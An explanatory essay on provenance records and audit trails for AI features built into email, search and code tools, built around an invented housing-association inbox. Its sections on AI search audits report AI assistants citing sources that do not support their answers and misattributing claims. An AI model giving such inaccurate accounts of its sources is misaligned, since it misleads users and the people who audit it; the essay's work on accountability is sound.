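# Provenance, audit trails and human intervention for AI features built into everyday software

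## What AI features inside ordinary software do, and how they go unseen

An embedded AI feature is an AI function inside a program that people use for some other purpose. Such features sort mail in email programs, search and summarise documents in office suites, and file cases in record-keeping systems. Unlike a chatbot, an embedded feature runs without anyone opening it, when a message arrives or a search begins. Its output appears on screen as an ordinary part of the program.

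When that output is wrong, somebody may later need to establish what the feature did, which version and settings it ran with, and who was responsible for it. They will need its provenance, meaning the history of its sources, the process that produced it and the person or organisation responsible. They will also need an audit trail, which is a log of events joined to records of versions, settings and approvals, so that an outsider can reconstruct what happened and who authorised it. Organisations also have to decide beforehand when the software should stop and a person take over. A problem specific to embedded features is that many of the people concerned may not know there is anything to ask about.

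### Labelling, ranking and acting

Embedded AI features mostly do three things, often in combination. They classify items, as when a spam filter marks an incoming message as junk. They rank items and usually show only the top of the list, so a search for "boiler contract" in a shared drive may match 400 documents and show ten. They also take actions, such as sending a reply, moving an attachment to a folder or deleting a message.

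A feature that only labels or ranks items can have much the same effect as one that deletes them. If a setting sends everything labelled junk to a folder that the program empties each month, the classifier in effect deletes mail. Ranking can hide a document without changing any files, since most people who search won't look as far as the 240th result.

Summaries and drafts now accompany all three functions. BetaNews' *Google is giving Gmail and AI boost with new Gemini-powered features* (2026) describes the Gmail features Google announced in January 2026. A long thread now opens with a summary of its key points. Paying subscribers can ask the inbox a question, such as which plumber quoted for the bathroom last year, and get a written answer instead of searching by keyword. Suggested Replies drafts a response in the user's tone for the user to approve. AI Inbox ranks urgent items and messages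 from "VIPs" higher, and it identifies VIPs from how often the user writes to them, the contacts list and the content of messages. It groups the results under two headings, suggested to-dos and topics to catch up on, according to NDTV Profit's *Gmail Introduces AI Inbox Feature To Summarise Messages*. The user therefore gets the ranking and the summary in a single briefing, and has to look elsewhere for anything it leaves out.

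AI has also been built into web search. *User experiences of Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) Search*, by the UK communications regulator Ofcom, describes AI summaries that answer a question directly from selected sources and typically appear above the ranked list of links. According to ICT Business' *UK Users Are Turning to AI Search*, Ofcom puts the share of keyword searches that return an AI-supported response at 30% and thinks this encourages passive adoption. People get these answers by searching, whether or not they wanted an AI product.

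These tools have also moved from private email into work email. Mehta (2026), in *More Gmail users can now use Gemini to skim through work emails*, reported in October that AI Inbox was reaching English-speaking US users of Workspace, Google's edition for organisations. A month later Sood (2026), in *Google brings Gemini email summaries and writing tools to more Gmail users*, reported that thread summaries and drafting help would reach many more workplace and school accounts within 15 days, for adults with Gmail's "smart features" switched on. The move matters because a work inbox holds other people's complaints, applications and repairs, rather than mostly its owner's affairs.

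### Provider, deployer, user and affected person

The provider is the company that develops the AI feature and supplies it under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the feature in its own work. The user is the person operating the software, usually one of the deployer's employees. The affected person is anyone whose message, file or case the feature handles, whether or not they use the software.

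In private life, one person largely fills these roles. Someone who reads their own Gmail is both the user and the main affected person, though a friend whose email Gmail places at the bottom is also affected, and may never have had a Gmail account. At work, different parties hold these roles, and they differ in what they know and what they can control. The provider understands how the feature works but has little idea what a given message means to the deployer. The deployer may be able to switch the feature off but generally cannot alter the model inside it. The user sees the feature's results. The affected person often has the most at stake but sees only a reply, a delay or nothing.

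### A worked example: the housing association's inbox

Consider a housing association, invented for the purpose, that receives 10,000 messages a month from tenants, contractors and neighbours. Of these, 300 report urgent repairs. The association's email program has a feature that marks messages as urgent or routine, with these results in a typical month:

| | Really urgent | Not urgent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
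| Marked "urgent" | 270 | 230 | 500 |
| Marked "routine" | 30 | 9,470 | 9,500 |
| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

The feature finds 270 of the 300 urgent repairs, or 90%. It labels 9,740 messages correctly, an accuracy of 97.4%. That accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because a feature that marked every message "routine" would be 97% accurate and find no urgent repairs.

Staff also come across false alarms more easily than missed repairs. They open the urgent pile first, so they see about ten of the 230 false alarms every working day. The 30 missed repairs are among 9,500 routine messages, roughly one in every 317, so someone could read through that pile for days without finding one.

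Besides labelling messages, the program ranks, summarises and files them, and answers some. Suppose a tenant has been writing about a parking permit, and in the sixth message of the thread she adds that water is coming through the kitchen ceiling next to the light. The program marks the thread "routine", places it below sixty others, summarises it as a permit query, sends an acknowledgement that promises an answer within ten working days, and files the thread under "Parking". Each later step makes the original mistake harder to notice. A repairs officer who glances at the thread sees only a permit query in the summary and moves on.

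In this story, the maker of the email program is the provider, the housing association is the deployer, the repairs officer is the user, and the tenant is the affected person.

### Unseen by whom?

"Unseen" has four meanings here, depending on who is looking.

Users can fail to notice an AI feature. When the repairs officer opens the inbox, nothing shows that a model chose the order of the messages. Even an officer who knows that the program "has AI in it" may not think of this while reading dozens of messages. An icon beside a summary helps a little, but the program can't put an icon beside a message that it leaves out of the list.

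The affected person may not notice the AI feature. The tenant receives an acknowledgement with the association's name at the bottom. She cannot see the label, the ranking or the summary, and if nobody calls for nine days, she will probably assume the landlord is slow.

The administrator who manages the deployer's accounts and settings can miss what an AI feature does. An update may have switched the feature on or changed its behaviour without the administrator noticing. Or the settings page may show that the feature is on but offer no way to look up what it did to one tenant's thread.

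An outside auditor, such as a regulator, an ombudsman or an expert witness, can also miss it, because they have to work from whatever the association can hand over. If the exported file contains only each message, its arrival time and its folder, the auditor cannot tell whether the officer or the program put the thread under "Parking", and cannot see that a "routine" label ever existed.

These are worth keeping apart because a remedy for one does little for the others. A badge that reads "summarised by AI" informs the officer but not the tenant. A notice on the association's website informs the tenants who read it, but gives the auditor nothing to examine. A detailed log helps the auditor, but the officer will never open it. Legal duties of disclosure, where they exist, may cover only one of these people.

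Being unseen is also a different problem from being unexplainable, and better explanations do not help people who do not know there is a model to explain. A model is unexplainable when nobody can give a usable account of why it produced a particular output. A chatbot can be unexplainable even though everyone using it knows it is there. A one-line rule that puts mail from unknown senders last is easy to explain, but the tenant whose mail it demotes still does not know the rule exists.

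Embedded AI features also differ from tools that staff use without their employer's approval, such as a private chatbot account into which they paste tenants' letters. Employees know when they are using an unapproved chatbot, but they can easily be unaware of an AI feature inside a program their organisation has licensed. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), which reports a survey covering 47 countries, found that almost half of the people who use AI at work admit to doing so inappropriately. "Inappropriately" may cover more than unapproved tools, but people can only admit to a use they know about. A ban on outside chatbots would not affect the feature in the association's inbox.

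### How many people know that they use AI features

The most widely circulated figure comes from Gallup (2025), which announced on 15 January 2025 that nearly all Americans regularly use AI-enabled products and almost two-thirds do not know it. Maese's *Americans Use AI in Everyday Products Without Realizing It* explains how Gallup got that figure. Between 26 November and 4 December 2024, Gallup asked nearly 4,000 US adults whether they had used an AI-enabled product in the past seven days. 36% said yes, 50% said no and 14% were unsure. Gallup also asked about six kinds of product: voice assistants, navigation apps, weather forecasts, social media, streaming services and online shopping. 99% had used at least one of them that week, and 83% had used at least four. Of those who had answered "no", half had used five or six.

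The headline 64% combines the "no" and "unsure" answers, and being unsure is not quite the same as being unaware. The definition of AI use is a larger problem. Gallup counts anyone who looked at a weather forecast as a user of AI, but a respondent who says "no" may not regard a weather app as AI. That explanation is less plausible for voice assistants such as Siri or Alexa, which 35% of those who said "no" had used that same week. None of the six products is email, search or office software, so the survey applies to embedded features at work only by analogy.

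Asking about particular technologies is a better test. *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), the University of Melbourne and KPMG's full report of the survey by Gillespie and her co-authors, covers 48,340 people surveyed between November 2024 and January 2025. They were asked whether they used social media, virtual assistants and facial recognition, and whether each relies on AI. Overall, 36% were unaware that these technologies do. The share was 47% for social media, which 90% of the sample use. In the 17 countries with earlier data, unawareness about social media was 44% in 2022 and 46% in 2024, so it did not fall as ChatGPT became widely known.

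The Melbourne researchers also asked how often people *intentionally* use AI tools, and told respondents to leave out passive use, where AI works behind the scenes in tools such as email filters and search engines. Two-thirds reported regular intentional use. That figure excludes passive use, which is the kind the housing association's staff encounter all day.

A survey that Samsung commissioned found a wider gap. According to Scripps News' *Survey reveals hidden ways AI runs daily phone features*, nine in ten of the 2,000 American adults surveyed use AI on their phones, but only 38% realise it. The figure deserves little weight, because the survey counted features as basic as automatic screen brightness, which makes almost everyone an AI user, and Samsung has an interest in that conclusion.

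The newest American numbers are from February 2026. Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026) reports that 36% of 5,119 adults say they interact with AI at least several times a day, while 34% say they do so less often than several times a week. Asked which technology first comes to mind when they think of AI, 29% named chatbots and 3% search engines. Nearly everyone (96%) has heard of AI, and Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) puts chatbot use at 49%, up from 33% in 2024. People seem to think of AI as something they open and talk to. However, the figures on how often people interact with AI record what they believe, and Pew did not check them against the software people used. An older survey, Pew Research Center's *Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities*, tested whether people could recognize six everyday uses of AI. Many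 Americans knew of common ones, but fewer could identify all six.

In a survey of 2,055 UK adults in June 2026, reported by Devlin, Stilgoe and colleagues in *AI*, most people thought it would be difficult or impossible to avoid exposure to AI (70%, according to the student newspaper Roar News). So people may well sense that AI is all around them without being able to say where. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) adds that 42% deliberately limit how much AI they use. But they can only limit the use they recognise, so someone who avoids ChatGPT but spends the day in an AI-sorted inbox has cut back less than they think. Kate Devlin, who led the work, argues that real consent requires being able to choose when AI is used and to opt out where it matters.

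Together, the surveys make it likely that a large minority of users, perhaps more, do not recognise AI in familiar products. Neither Gallup nor the Melbourne team tested email, search or office programs, and what they measured is even further from what a tenant knows about her landlord's software.

### The argument for concern

The case that embedded features need special attention comes down to three premises:

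1. The program keeps no separate record of the feature's influence on a case.
2. The people concerned do not know to ask about it.
3. Without a record or a question, nobody can trace an error to the feature or correct it.

If all three hold, such errors will tend to persist however good everyone's intentions are.

The first premise will be true of some products and false of others. One email program may log every label, another may record only that a message changed folders, and even a program that keeps a log may miss entries. The survey evidence supports the second premise, with the limits already described.

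The third premise is too strong as it stands, because some errors surface without any help from records. The tenant with the wet ceiling rings up after two days, an officer sends a plumber, and the association has corrected the case but not the feature. The officer apologises for what he or she believes was an oversight, and next month the model still marks leaks reported in the sixth message of a thread as routine. The premise therefore holds for mistakes in the feature, but much less for mistakes in single cases.

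Staff see and complain about the 230 false alarms but don't see the 30 missed repairs, so if anyone adjusts the feature, they will probably make it mark fewer messages as urgent. Unless it also gets better at telling urgent messages from the rest, it may then miss more repairs.

The worst case is when there is no record and nobody asks, because either a record or a question can partly make up for the lack of the other. If the tenant asks and there is no record, the association can run her message through the feature again, though the provider may have changed the model since. If there is a record, an auditor can check a sample of the messages marked routine even if nobody asks.

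### The case for software that stays out of the way

Many designers regard going unnoticed as the goal. *The Computer for the 21st Century* (Weiser, 1991), the classic statement of this view, opens with "The most profound technologies are those that disappear." Weiser, a computer scientist at the research centre PARC in California, thought that this follows from human psychology. Once people have learned something well enough, they stop being aware of it, as a passer-by takes in a street sign without consciously reading it, and they are free to think about something else only after that.

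Weiser's example was the electric motor. A factory around 1900 had a single engine that drove dozens or hundreds of machines through shafts and pulleys. Motors later became so small and cheap that a typical car of Weiser's day had 22 of them, plus 25 solenoids, to start the engine, wipe the windscreen and lock the doors. Weiser wrote that a driver who paid close attention might notice each one start, "but there would be no point to it".

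Spam filtering is the example closest to the housing association. Mail programs have been removing junk for decades, and hardly anyone wants to approve each removal. A notice for every label would take up the time the filter saves, and people would soon dismiss the notices unread. PhoneArena's *New Samsung study finds you are probably using AI on your phone* takes the same view of today's phones, arguing that the best AI is the kind nobody notices, provided it keeps to the privacy restrictions. On this view, the awareness surveys are evidence of success, because a product is working if half its users never think about its AI.

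This argument is persuasive for the user but weaker for everyone else. A driver discovers a failed wiper motor the next time it rains, but a wrongly labelled message looks exactly like a correctly labelled one. The driver also gets both the convenience and the breakdowns, while at the housing association the officer gets the convenience and the tenant is left with the leak. Even with a spam folder, which the recipient can open and search, the sender can't check whether their message is there.

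Weiser worried about a different danger of invisible computers, that employers, officials and marketing firms would misuse the information that made the computers so convenient. He liked a rule proposed by Jim Morris of Carnegie Mellon University, that computers should have the same privacy safeguards as the physical world. A burglar can get through a locked door but leaves evidence behind, so an intruder in a computer should leave "the digital equivalent of fingerprints". Weiser did not extend this rule about break-ins to the routine work of software, but it does suggest that a system can stay out of sight in use and still leave traces for later. Nothing in his case for unobtrusive computing counts against keeping those traces.

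Another objection, based on those traces, is that software already records far more than clerks did. In a paper office, somebody sorted the post into trays without noting why each letter went where it did. An email program can record when each message arrived, when someone answered it and which folder it ended up in, and can often keep those records for years. The housing association's email is rather well documented compared with the paper office it replaced.

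Software with embedded AI features keeps more records than a clerk sorting letters did, and it is fairer to compare it with that clerk than with a perfect archive that never existed. But a supervisor could ask the clerk why a letter about the ceiling was in the parking tray and get some sort of answer, and a clerk who had made that mistake once would look out for it afterwards. A clerk's bad habit also stayed in one office, while a provider may supply the same model to thousands of organisations at once. The software's records help only if they include the kind of facts the clerk could have supplied on request: what label the message received, which version of the model assigned it, and whether a person or the program moved the thread.

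## Provenance: where a label, a ranking or a summary came from

Facts about a message's label and filing are part of its provenance, a term older than computing. Archivists use it to mean the person or organisation that created and kept a record. Their long-standing rule of *respect des fonds* forbids mixing one creator's records with another's, because a record loses meaning outside its setting. For example, a tenant's letter about a leaking ceiling shows that the landlord knew about the leak if it is found in the landlord's repairs file, but only that she wrote it if it is found among her own papers.

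For an archived letter, provenance only needs to record who created it and who has kept it, because the letter no longer changes. Software makes labels and summaries from other material and may remake them later, so their provenance also has to record the sources and the process.

### Entities, activities and agents

The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web, published *PROV-DM* (2013) as a standard way to record such histories. It uses three building blocks. An *entity* is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a web page or a printed book. An *activity* takes place over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An *agent*, which can be a person, an organisation or running software, bears some responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent's actions.

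For the tenant's message about the kitchen ceiling, the chain looks like this:

| Activity | What it used | What it produced | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | | Sixth message in the thread, reporting the leak | The tenant |
| Labelling | The thread | The label "routine" | The classifier, on behalf of the association |
| Summarising | The thread | The summary "permit query" | The summariser, on behalf of the association |
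| Replying | A template, with the label as trigger | An acknowledgement promising an answer in ten working days | The email program, on behalf of the association |

In the last row, the label triggers the reply but contributes no words to it. W3C has a separate relation for an entity that triggers an activity. The sentence about ten working days came from a template that somebody at the association wrote, perhaps years ago. An investigator who looks only for the source of the text will find the template but miss the label, which is why the tenant received that text.

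W3C also defines "on behalf of" as a relation, which it calls delegation. The party that delegates the work keeps some responsibility for the outcome, though the W3C model doesn't specify how much. The association therefore can't assign all the responsibility to the software.

Using something is also different from deriving something from it. In W3C's example, an artist mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas, so the painting would not normally count as derived from that paint. If the record shows that the summariser read all six messages, the leak in the sixth is like the unused paint, and the fault lies with the model, which had the leak in its input and left it out. The officer would see the same summary if the program had made it after the fifth message and never refreshed it, but then the refresh would need fixing, not the model.

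### Explanations, citations and bylines

Provenance covers the text, the model version and the settings, but it doesn't explain why the classifier chose "routine", or why "permit" outweighed "ceiling". An officer could ask a chatbot for the reason and get a fluent answer, but that answer is a guess unless the chatbot can consult a record of what happened.

An investigator who has the provenance can at least run the same version on the same text, delete the word "permit" and see whether the label changes. This works less well for summaries and drafts. The TODO Group, a forum for the offices that manage organisations' open-source software, points out that running the same prompt twice may produce different outputs. Someone therefore has to save the original output.

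A citation points the reader to a source that should support a statement, whereas provenance identifies the sources used to produce it. A byline assigns credit and responsibility but doesn't show how the text was produced. The association's name at the bottom of the acknowledgement is accurate because the association is responsible for the message, but nobody there wrote it or read it before it was sent.

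### Summaries of summaries, mixed sentences and ranked lists

Suppose the repairs manager receives a weekly digest, which the program composes from its own thread summaries. The digest mentions a permit query but no leak. A record that traces the digest only to the summary is accurate but useless, because the summary doesn't mention the leak either. *AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026), which describes a small open-source recording tool, treats each step as an event linked to the events it depended on, and defines the provenance of a conclusion as everything reachable by following those links backwards. In this case, the links lead from the digest through the summary to the tenant's own words. The trail breaks if the program overwrites each summary when it makes a new one.

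Sentences that a person and a model both edit are harder to describe in a word or two. Suppose the officer types "Someone will call about the leak". The drafting tool changes this to "A member of our repairs team will contact you within 24 hours", and the officer changes 24 to 48. In W3C's terms, these are three entities, each a revision of the one before. The officer wrote the first, the tool produced the second, and the officer edited that to make the third. If the association misses the deadline, it matters that the tool introduced the promise and the officer set its length. Only the intermediate drafts show this; an "AI-assisted" tag or the officer's name on the finished sentence does not. Whether to keep those drafts is a separate record-keeping question.

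With a ranked list, every document may have an impeccable history while the list has none. W3C treats a collection as an entity with its own provenance, separate from that of its members. Take the search for "boiler contract" that matched 400 documents and showed ten. To reconstruct it later, the association would need:

- the query, including any rewording of it by the program
- the candidate set, meaning the 400 documents that competed for a place
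- the version of the ranking model and its settings
- the signals, which are the facts the model weighed about each document, such as its age or how often the user had opened it
- the final order, and how much of it appeared on the screen.

The candidate set is the easiest of these to do without, since 390 of the 400 documents never reached the screen, but without it an auditor can't distinguish a document that ranked 240th from one that the search never considered, perhaps because the index was out of date. The signals also have to be saved at the time of the search. How often a user opens a document or writes to a sender will have changed by next month, so running the search again may give a different order.

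Rankings need provenance more than summaries do. Readers can object to a sentence in a bad summary, but they cannot notice that a document is missing from a ranking unless they already know it exists.

### Where AI answers in search come from

AI answers in web search have all of these problems, and outsiders can test them in a way they can't test a private inbox. Most such answers come from a method called retrieval-augmented generation, which works roughly as follows:

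1. The system turns the user's words into one or more search queries.
2. A search engine finds matching pages and ranks them.
3. The system copies passages from some of those pages into the model's input, together with the question.
4. The model writes the answer piece by piece, drawing on the passages and on whatever it absorbed in training.
5. The system places links beside the sentences. Depending on the design, the model writes the reference markers as it goes, or a separate program matches finished sentences to pages afterwards.

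Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, combine a custom version of its Gemini model with the company's ranking system and database of facts (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, 2026). Google argues that a model tied to retrieved pages is less likely to make things up. But outsiders often cannot see how a platform selects sources, writes its answer and displays citations, according to *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026).

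A link beside a sentence doesn't prove that the sentence came from the linked page. The model may have drawn the sentence from its training or from another page in the input, and the link may be there because the linked page covers the same subject. Even when the linked page contains the fact, the model may have drawn it from training. Researchers outside the system can check whether a page *supports* a sentence but not whether the sentence came from it, so support is the closest they can get to measuring provenance.

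*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union carried out with the BBC, is one of the largest cross-country studies of AI answers to news questions. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 common news questions in 14 languages. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, editorialising and the separation of opinion from fact. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, with significant ones in 31% of answers, compared with 20% for accuracy.

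Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. In one case, Gemini repeatedly credited CBC News for an account of the Los Angeles fires, then listed five sources, none of them CBC. The Finnish broadcaster Yle used the term "ceremonial citations" for references that look like research but don't support the text.

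The 72% may be too high for ordinary use. The broadcasters began each question by asking the assistant to use their own content where possible, and EBU suspects that Gemini's answers only claimed to do so. The raters were also judging the treatment of their own journalism by products that compete for their audience. The products were already changing, too. In the BBC's part of the sample, the share of answers with a significant problem of any kind fell from 51% to 37% between the BBC's first test and this one.

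Markowska (2026), in *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC*, reports that a Polish readership institute repeated the exercise and presented similar results in January 2026. For another later study, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to chatbots every day for ten weeks. The answers to many of the 22 questions it analysed were accurate and reliable, but the chatbots attributed claims to sources inconsistently.

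AI Overviews appear without being requested, so they are closer than chatbots to the feature in the housing association's inbox. Three audits have checked their links. Xu and co-authors ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026 and split the resulting overviews into 98,020 single claims. They found that the cited pages did not support 11.0% of the claims; 4.1% conflicted with the pages, and 7.0% did not appear in the text the researchers could retrieve. The 7.0% matters more for provenance because those claims must have come from somewhere else, unless the pages contained them in a form the researchers' software could not read, whereas a conflicting claim may be a misreading of the cited page.

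Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, got a much worse result in September 2026 with 3,611 health questions. They estimate that the cited pages supported only 56.7% of the cited statements they could check. Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims with no citation. When a parent asked whether to call a doctor about a child's bumped head, the overview included an instruction to keep the child awake that was in none of the cited pages. Overviews were also more likely to cite nothing on high-risk questions (17.6%) than on low-risk ones (6.4%).

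The gap between the two figures for unsupported text, 11% and about 43%, probably comes partly from the questions. The health questions averaged 44 words and often came with complications, while trending searches tend to be short. The units also differ, and a statement that contains three facts can fail because of one. The checking software probably matters too. Agnoli and colleagues used a program called HallOumi, which disagreed with human coders on 19 of 100 test statements. In 16 of those, the humans found support that the program had missed. The researchers corrected for this, but they based the correction on a small sample.

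The start-up Oumi, which makes HallOumi, carried out the remaining audit for the *New York Times*, using its own software to judge whether the links supported the answers. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that the links did not fully support 37% of correct answers in October and 56% in February, after Google moved to a newer Gemini model. Accuracy improved over the same period. The study covered 4,326 searches, and Google says it has "serious holes".

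The true rate is unsettled, but the last two audits agree that accuracy and source support are separate. Agnoli's team found no relationship between an overview's accuracy and how well its sources supported it. A user may get a correct answer but find that the link doesn't help them trace where it came from.

A reader also cannot work out the candidate set from the ordinary results on the same page. Xu and colleagues found that 29.8% of the websites cited in overviews did not appear on the first page of results. In the health audit, overviews cited only 44.4% of the top five results.

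Even a correct link to a publisher may not show how an AI tool obtained the publisher's text. *AI answers cite ‘narrow range’ of top newsbrands* (Tobitt, 2026) reports on a study by the think tank IPPR in which the BBC accounted for 31% of Perplexity's links to publishers, although the BBC blocks Perplexity's crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. Perplexity says it respects such blocks and works with outside crawling companies.

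Readers can't always trace a claim to its origin. One Gemini answer in the EBU study relied on a Wikipedia page, which attributed the claim to "some media outlets" and referred to a *Le Monde* article behind a paywall. The cited page may well be machine-written, too. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) sent 712 questions on politics, health and the environment to four AI search engines and ran the cited pages through a detector, which classed about 16% of the unique sources as AI-generated. That figure is an estimate because detectors make mistakes, but an answer that cites one of those pages may well be summarizing text that was already a summary of other sources.

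Checking links also misses what an answer leaves out. The summary "permit query" would pass all these audits because the thread does contain a permit query. *Claim-Gated Source-Risk Auditing for Generative Search* (2026) proposes checking both whether the citation supports the answer's words and whether the answer preserves a material relationship from its source. So far the paper has shown only that its checker follows its own rules. According to the paper, measuring how common omissions are would still require independent human labels.

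The EBU's broadcasters caught some omissions. Perplexity generated the claim that the Portuguese broadcaster RTP had no information on why people hate Tesla, although RTP had published articles on the subject. RTP's staff noticed because they knew their own archive, but an ordinary reader would have had no reason to doubt the claim.

### Signed credentials and watermarks

Another approach is to attach the provenance to the item itself. The best-known standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. A camera or editing program that follows the standard adds a *manifest* to the file, with statements such as "this camera took the picture" or "an AI tool filled in the sky". The manifest includes a hash, a short code that is computed from the file's contents and changes if they change. The camera or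 program signs the manifest with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature against a public certificate.

A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key made those statements about this exact file. It doesn't show that the statements are true, and a photograph of a staged scene can have a valid credential. Credentials are also easy to lose. A screenshot is a new file without the old manifest, and many websites and messaging apps recompress images and discard the attached data. A missing credential therefore reveals almost nothing about where a picture came from.

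Watermarks survive copying better because they are part of the content. An image generator can build a faint pattern into the pixels that a detector can find even after some cropping or compression. The detector can show only that a certain company's generator probably made the image, not which sources were used or who approved the result. For text, the usual method slightly shifts the model's choices among plausible next words, and the detector looks for the statistical trace. Detection requires a fairly long passage, and rewording or translation weakens the trace.

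Neither watermarks nor credentials suit the housing association's problem. The label "routine" is one word that the classifier picked from two options, which is too little text to carry a watermark. A ranking puts existing documents in order, so it generates no content to mark. Any credential on the document that never appeared would cover how the file was made, not its place in the list.

Images pass between strangers, so it helps if each file carries its history. A label mostly stays in the database of the program that made it, so the program can record the model version in the next column. That entry can then go into an audit trail, where a chain of hashes can make later changes detectable.

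### Who wrote this commit?

Programmers have recorded the provenance of code for decades, and AI has already caused a dispute over how they do it. Most use Git, which saves each change to the code as a *commit* with a name, a time and a message. The TODO Group notes that Git records who committed a change, and automated tests record whether it passed. Months later, an auditor may not be able to learn from those records whether a model wrote the code, what instructions it was given, or who reviewed it.

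Developers can credit a colleague by adding a "Co-authored-by" line to the commit message. Version 1.117 of VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, began adding such a line for Copilot, its AI assistant, by default. Attested Delivery's *Recording AI Authorship in Provenance* reports that a bug credited Copilot with code completions it had not produced, even when the developer had switched AI features off. Microsoft reversed the default in the next version and made permanent fixes in the one after.

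The bug made the "Co-authored-by" line false, but the line would have been a poor choice even without the bug, because it is for people who share the credit for a change. According to Attested Delivery, the Linux kernel project instead asks for an "Assisted-by" line that gives the tool and its version. It also forbids AI agents to add the "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies that a contributor has the right to submit the code. The open-source project Fedora uses a line similar to "Assisted-by" and holds the human contributor fully accountable. These rules match W3C's distinction between who took part in an activity and who the result is attributed to.

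Someone or something still has to add the "Assisted-by" line. Attested Delivery offers a script that adds it when a setting on the developer's machine names an AI tool, but the script could easily miss code pasted in from a chatbot in a browser. The article also recommends signing the information when the software is built. The signature shows which build process produced the record, but the record still repeats whatever the commit messages contained. The line is therefore decent evidence that a tool helped, but its absence is weak evidence that none did.

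The VS Code episode also shows that a program's record can overstate its use of AI, an error few people would think to check for. W3C allows for this with "provenance of provenance", which records who made a provenance record and when. For the "routine" label, that means noting whether the email program, the provider's server or the association's own system made the record.

### What it costs, and how much to keep

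Keeping all this for 10,000 messages a month would take little processing time and a manageable amount of storage. Nakrani measured about 22 microseconds to record an event with his tool on a single processor core. At four events per message, the association would need less than a second of processing time a month. Nakrani was benchmarking his own software, but his figure could be wrong by a factor of a hundred without changing the conclusion. If staff ran 2,000 searches a month with 400 candidates each, and every entry took 100 bytes, the candidate sets would fill 80 megabytes.

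The more serious drawbacks are the loss of privacy, the staff time and the need to bargain with the provider. A record of every search and summary shows what each employee looked at and duplicates tenants' accounts of their debts and illnesses. Nakrani's tool can store a hash instead of a document. The hash proves exactly which text went in, provided somebody still has the text to compare. Somebody also has to maintain the records, and the TODO Group lists the extra burden on developers and maintainers among its open questions. The association also cannot record a model version or a signal that the provider won't disclose.

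The usual reply is to record more provenance where an error would have more serious consequences. W3C's model permits this, since the level of detail can vary by application. The association could record the label, the time and the model version for every message, and save drafts, intermediate summaries and candidate sets only for messages about repairs, complaints and evictions.

That is sensible unless the feature's own label decides which messages get the full record. The tenant's thread would then get the short one, because the program had filed it as a routine parking matter, and the errors most worth investigating would have the least detailed records. It is safer to set the level of detail by what the feature can do, for example by keeping a fuller record whenever it sends a reply in the association's name.

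The short entry should also include a hash of the text the model read, which adds 32 bytes. As long as the association still has the messages, an investigator can hash the first five, then all six, and see which result matches the entry. That would show whether the program had read about the leak when it marked the thread "routine".

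## Audit trails: what a log must contain and why it can still be wrong

The label, the time, the model version and a hash of the text would let the association work out what the program did with the tenant's message. But an audit trail also has to show who allowed that version of the model to sort the repairs inbox, and whether anyone has changed the entry since.

### What makes a log an audit trail

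*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) defines an audit trail as a chronological, tamper-evident record that links technical events to the decisions people made about them. "Tamper-evident" means that later changes leave a detectable trace. The technical events include new model versions, changed settings and test results. On the human side, an *approval* authorises something, such as the use of a model in a particular inbox. A *waiver* allows an exception to a normal control for a limited time or purpose. In an *attestation*, someone vouches for a statement, such as that the tests covered repairs messages. Each of these records the person responsible and their reason.

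The definition comes from work on large language models, the models behind chatbots, but it fits an email classifier just as well. Ojewale and colleagues use a hypothetical example to show why the record should include approvals. A bank's chatbot recommends a mortgage that the bank's underwriters later find unsuitable for the customer. The bank has most of the facts it needs, but they are scattered across test records, configuration files and email threads, so its investigators struggle to establish which version was live that day and who had approved it.

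Four other things are easy to confuse with an audit trail:

- An *access log* lists who opened which file and when. It would show that the repairs officer opened the tenant's thread at 10:42, but not that a model had already labelled it.
- *Performance telemetry* measures how well the software is running, mainly for engineers. The classifier returned a label quickly and without crashing, so telemetry would count the tenant's message as a success.
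- A *model card* is a document in which a provider describes a model's purpose, test results and limits. It describes the model at release and leaves out what happened in one inbox in March.
- An *audit* is an examination that people carry out. The trail is evidence for it.

### One entry, filled in

Ojewale and colleagues propose a short list of core fields, mainly for the history of a model: its training, approval and release. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, present a prototype for AI agents, programs that carry out long series of actions, and their list describes single actions in more detail. Combining the two and dropping what an email classifier doesn't need gives an entry like this one for the tenant's sixth message:

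| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number and time | 18,204; 3 March 2026, 09:14:07 |
| Event | Label assigned to thread |
| Actor | Urgency classifier, on behalf of the association |
| Where it ran | Repairs inbox |
| Model and settings | Classifier version 4.2, settings version 17 |
| Input | Hash of the six messages |
| Output | "Routine" |
| Effect | Acknowledgement triggered (entry 18,205) |
| Human approval of this action | None required |
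| Approval of the feature | Head of repairs, 12 January, for version 4.1 |
| Previous entry's hash | 32 bytes |
| This entry's hash | 32 bytes |

The most useful fact here is that the head of repairs approved version 4.1, but version 4.2 was running. The provider may have updated the model in February, and nobody at the association looked at it again. A reader needs both the technical fields and the approval to see the mismatch.

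Entering "none required" in the approval field is better than leaving it blank, which could mean that nobody approved the label or that the software doesn't record approvals. For actions, Bindschaedler and colleagues also separate what the model proposed, what the program ran and what changed as a result. If the program tries to send the tenant an acknowledgement and the mail server rejects it, a log that records only the attempt will wrongly list her as informed.

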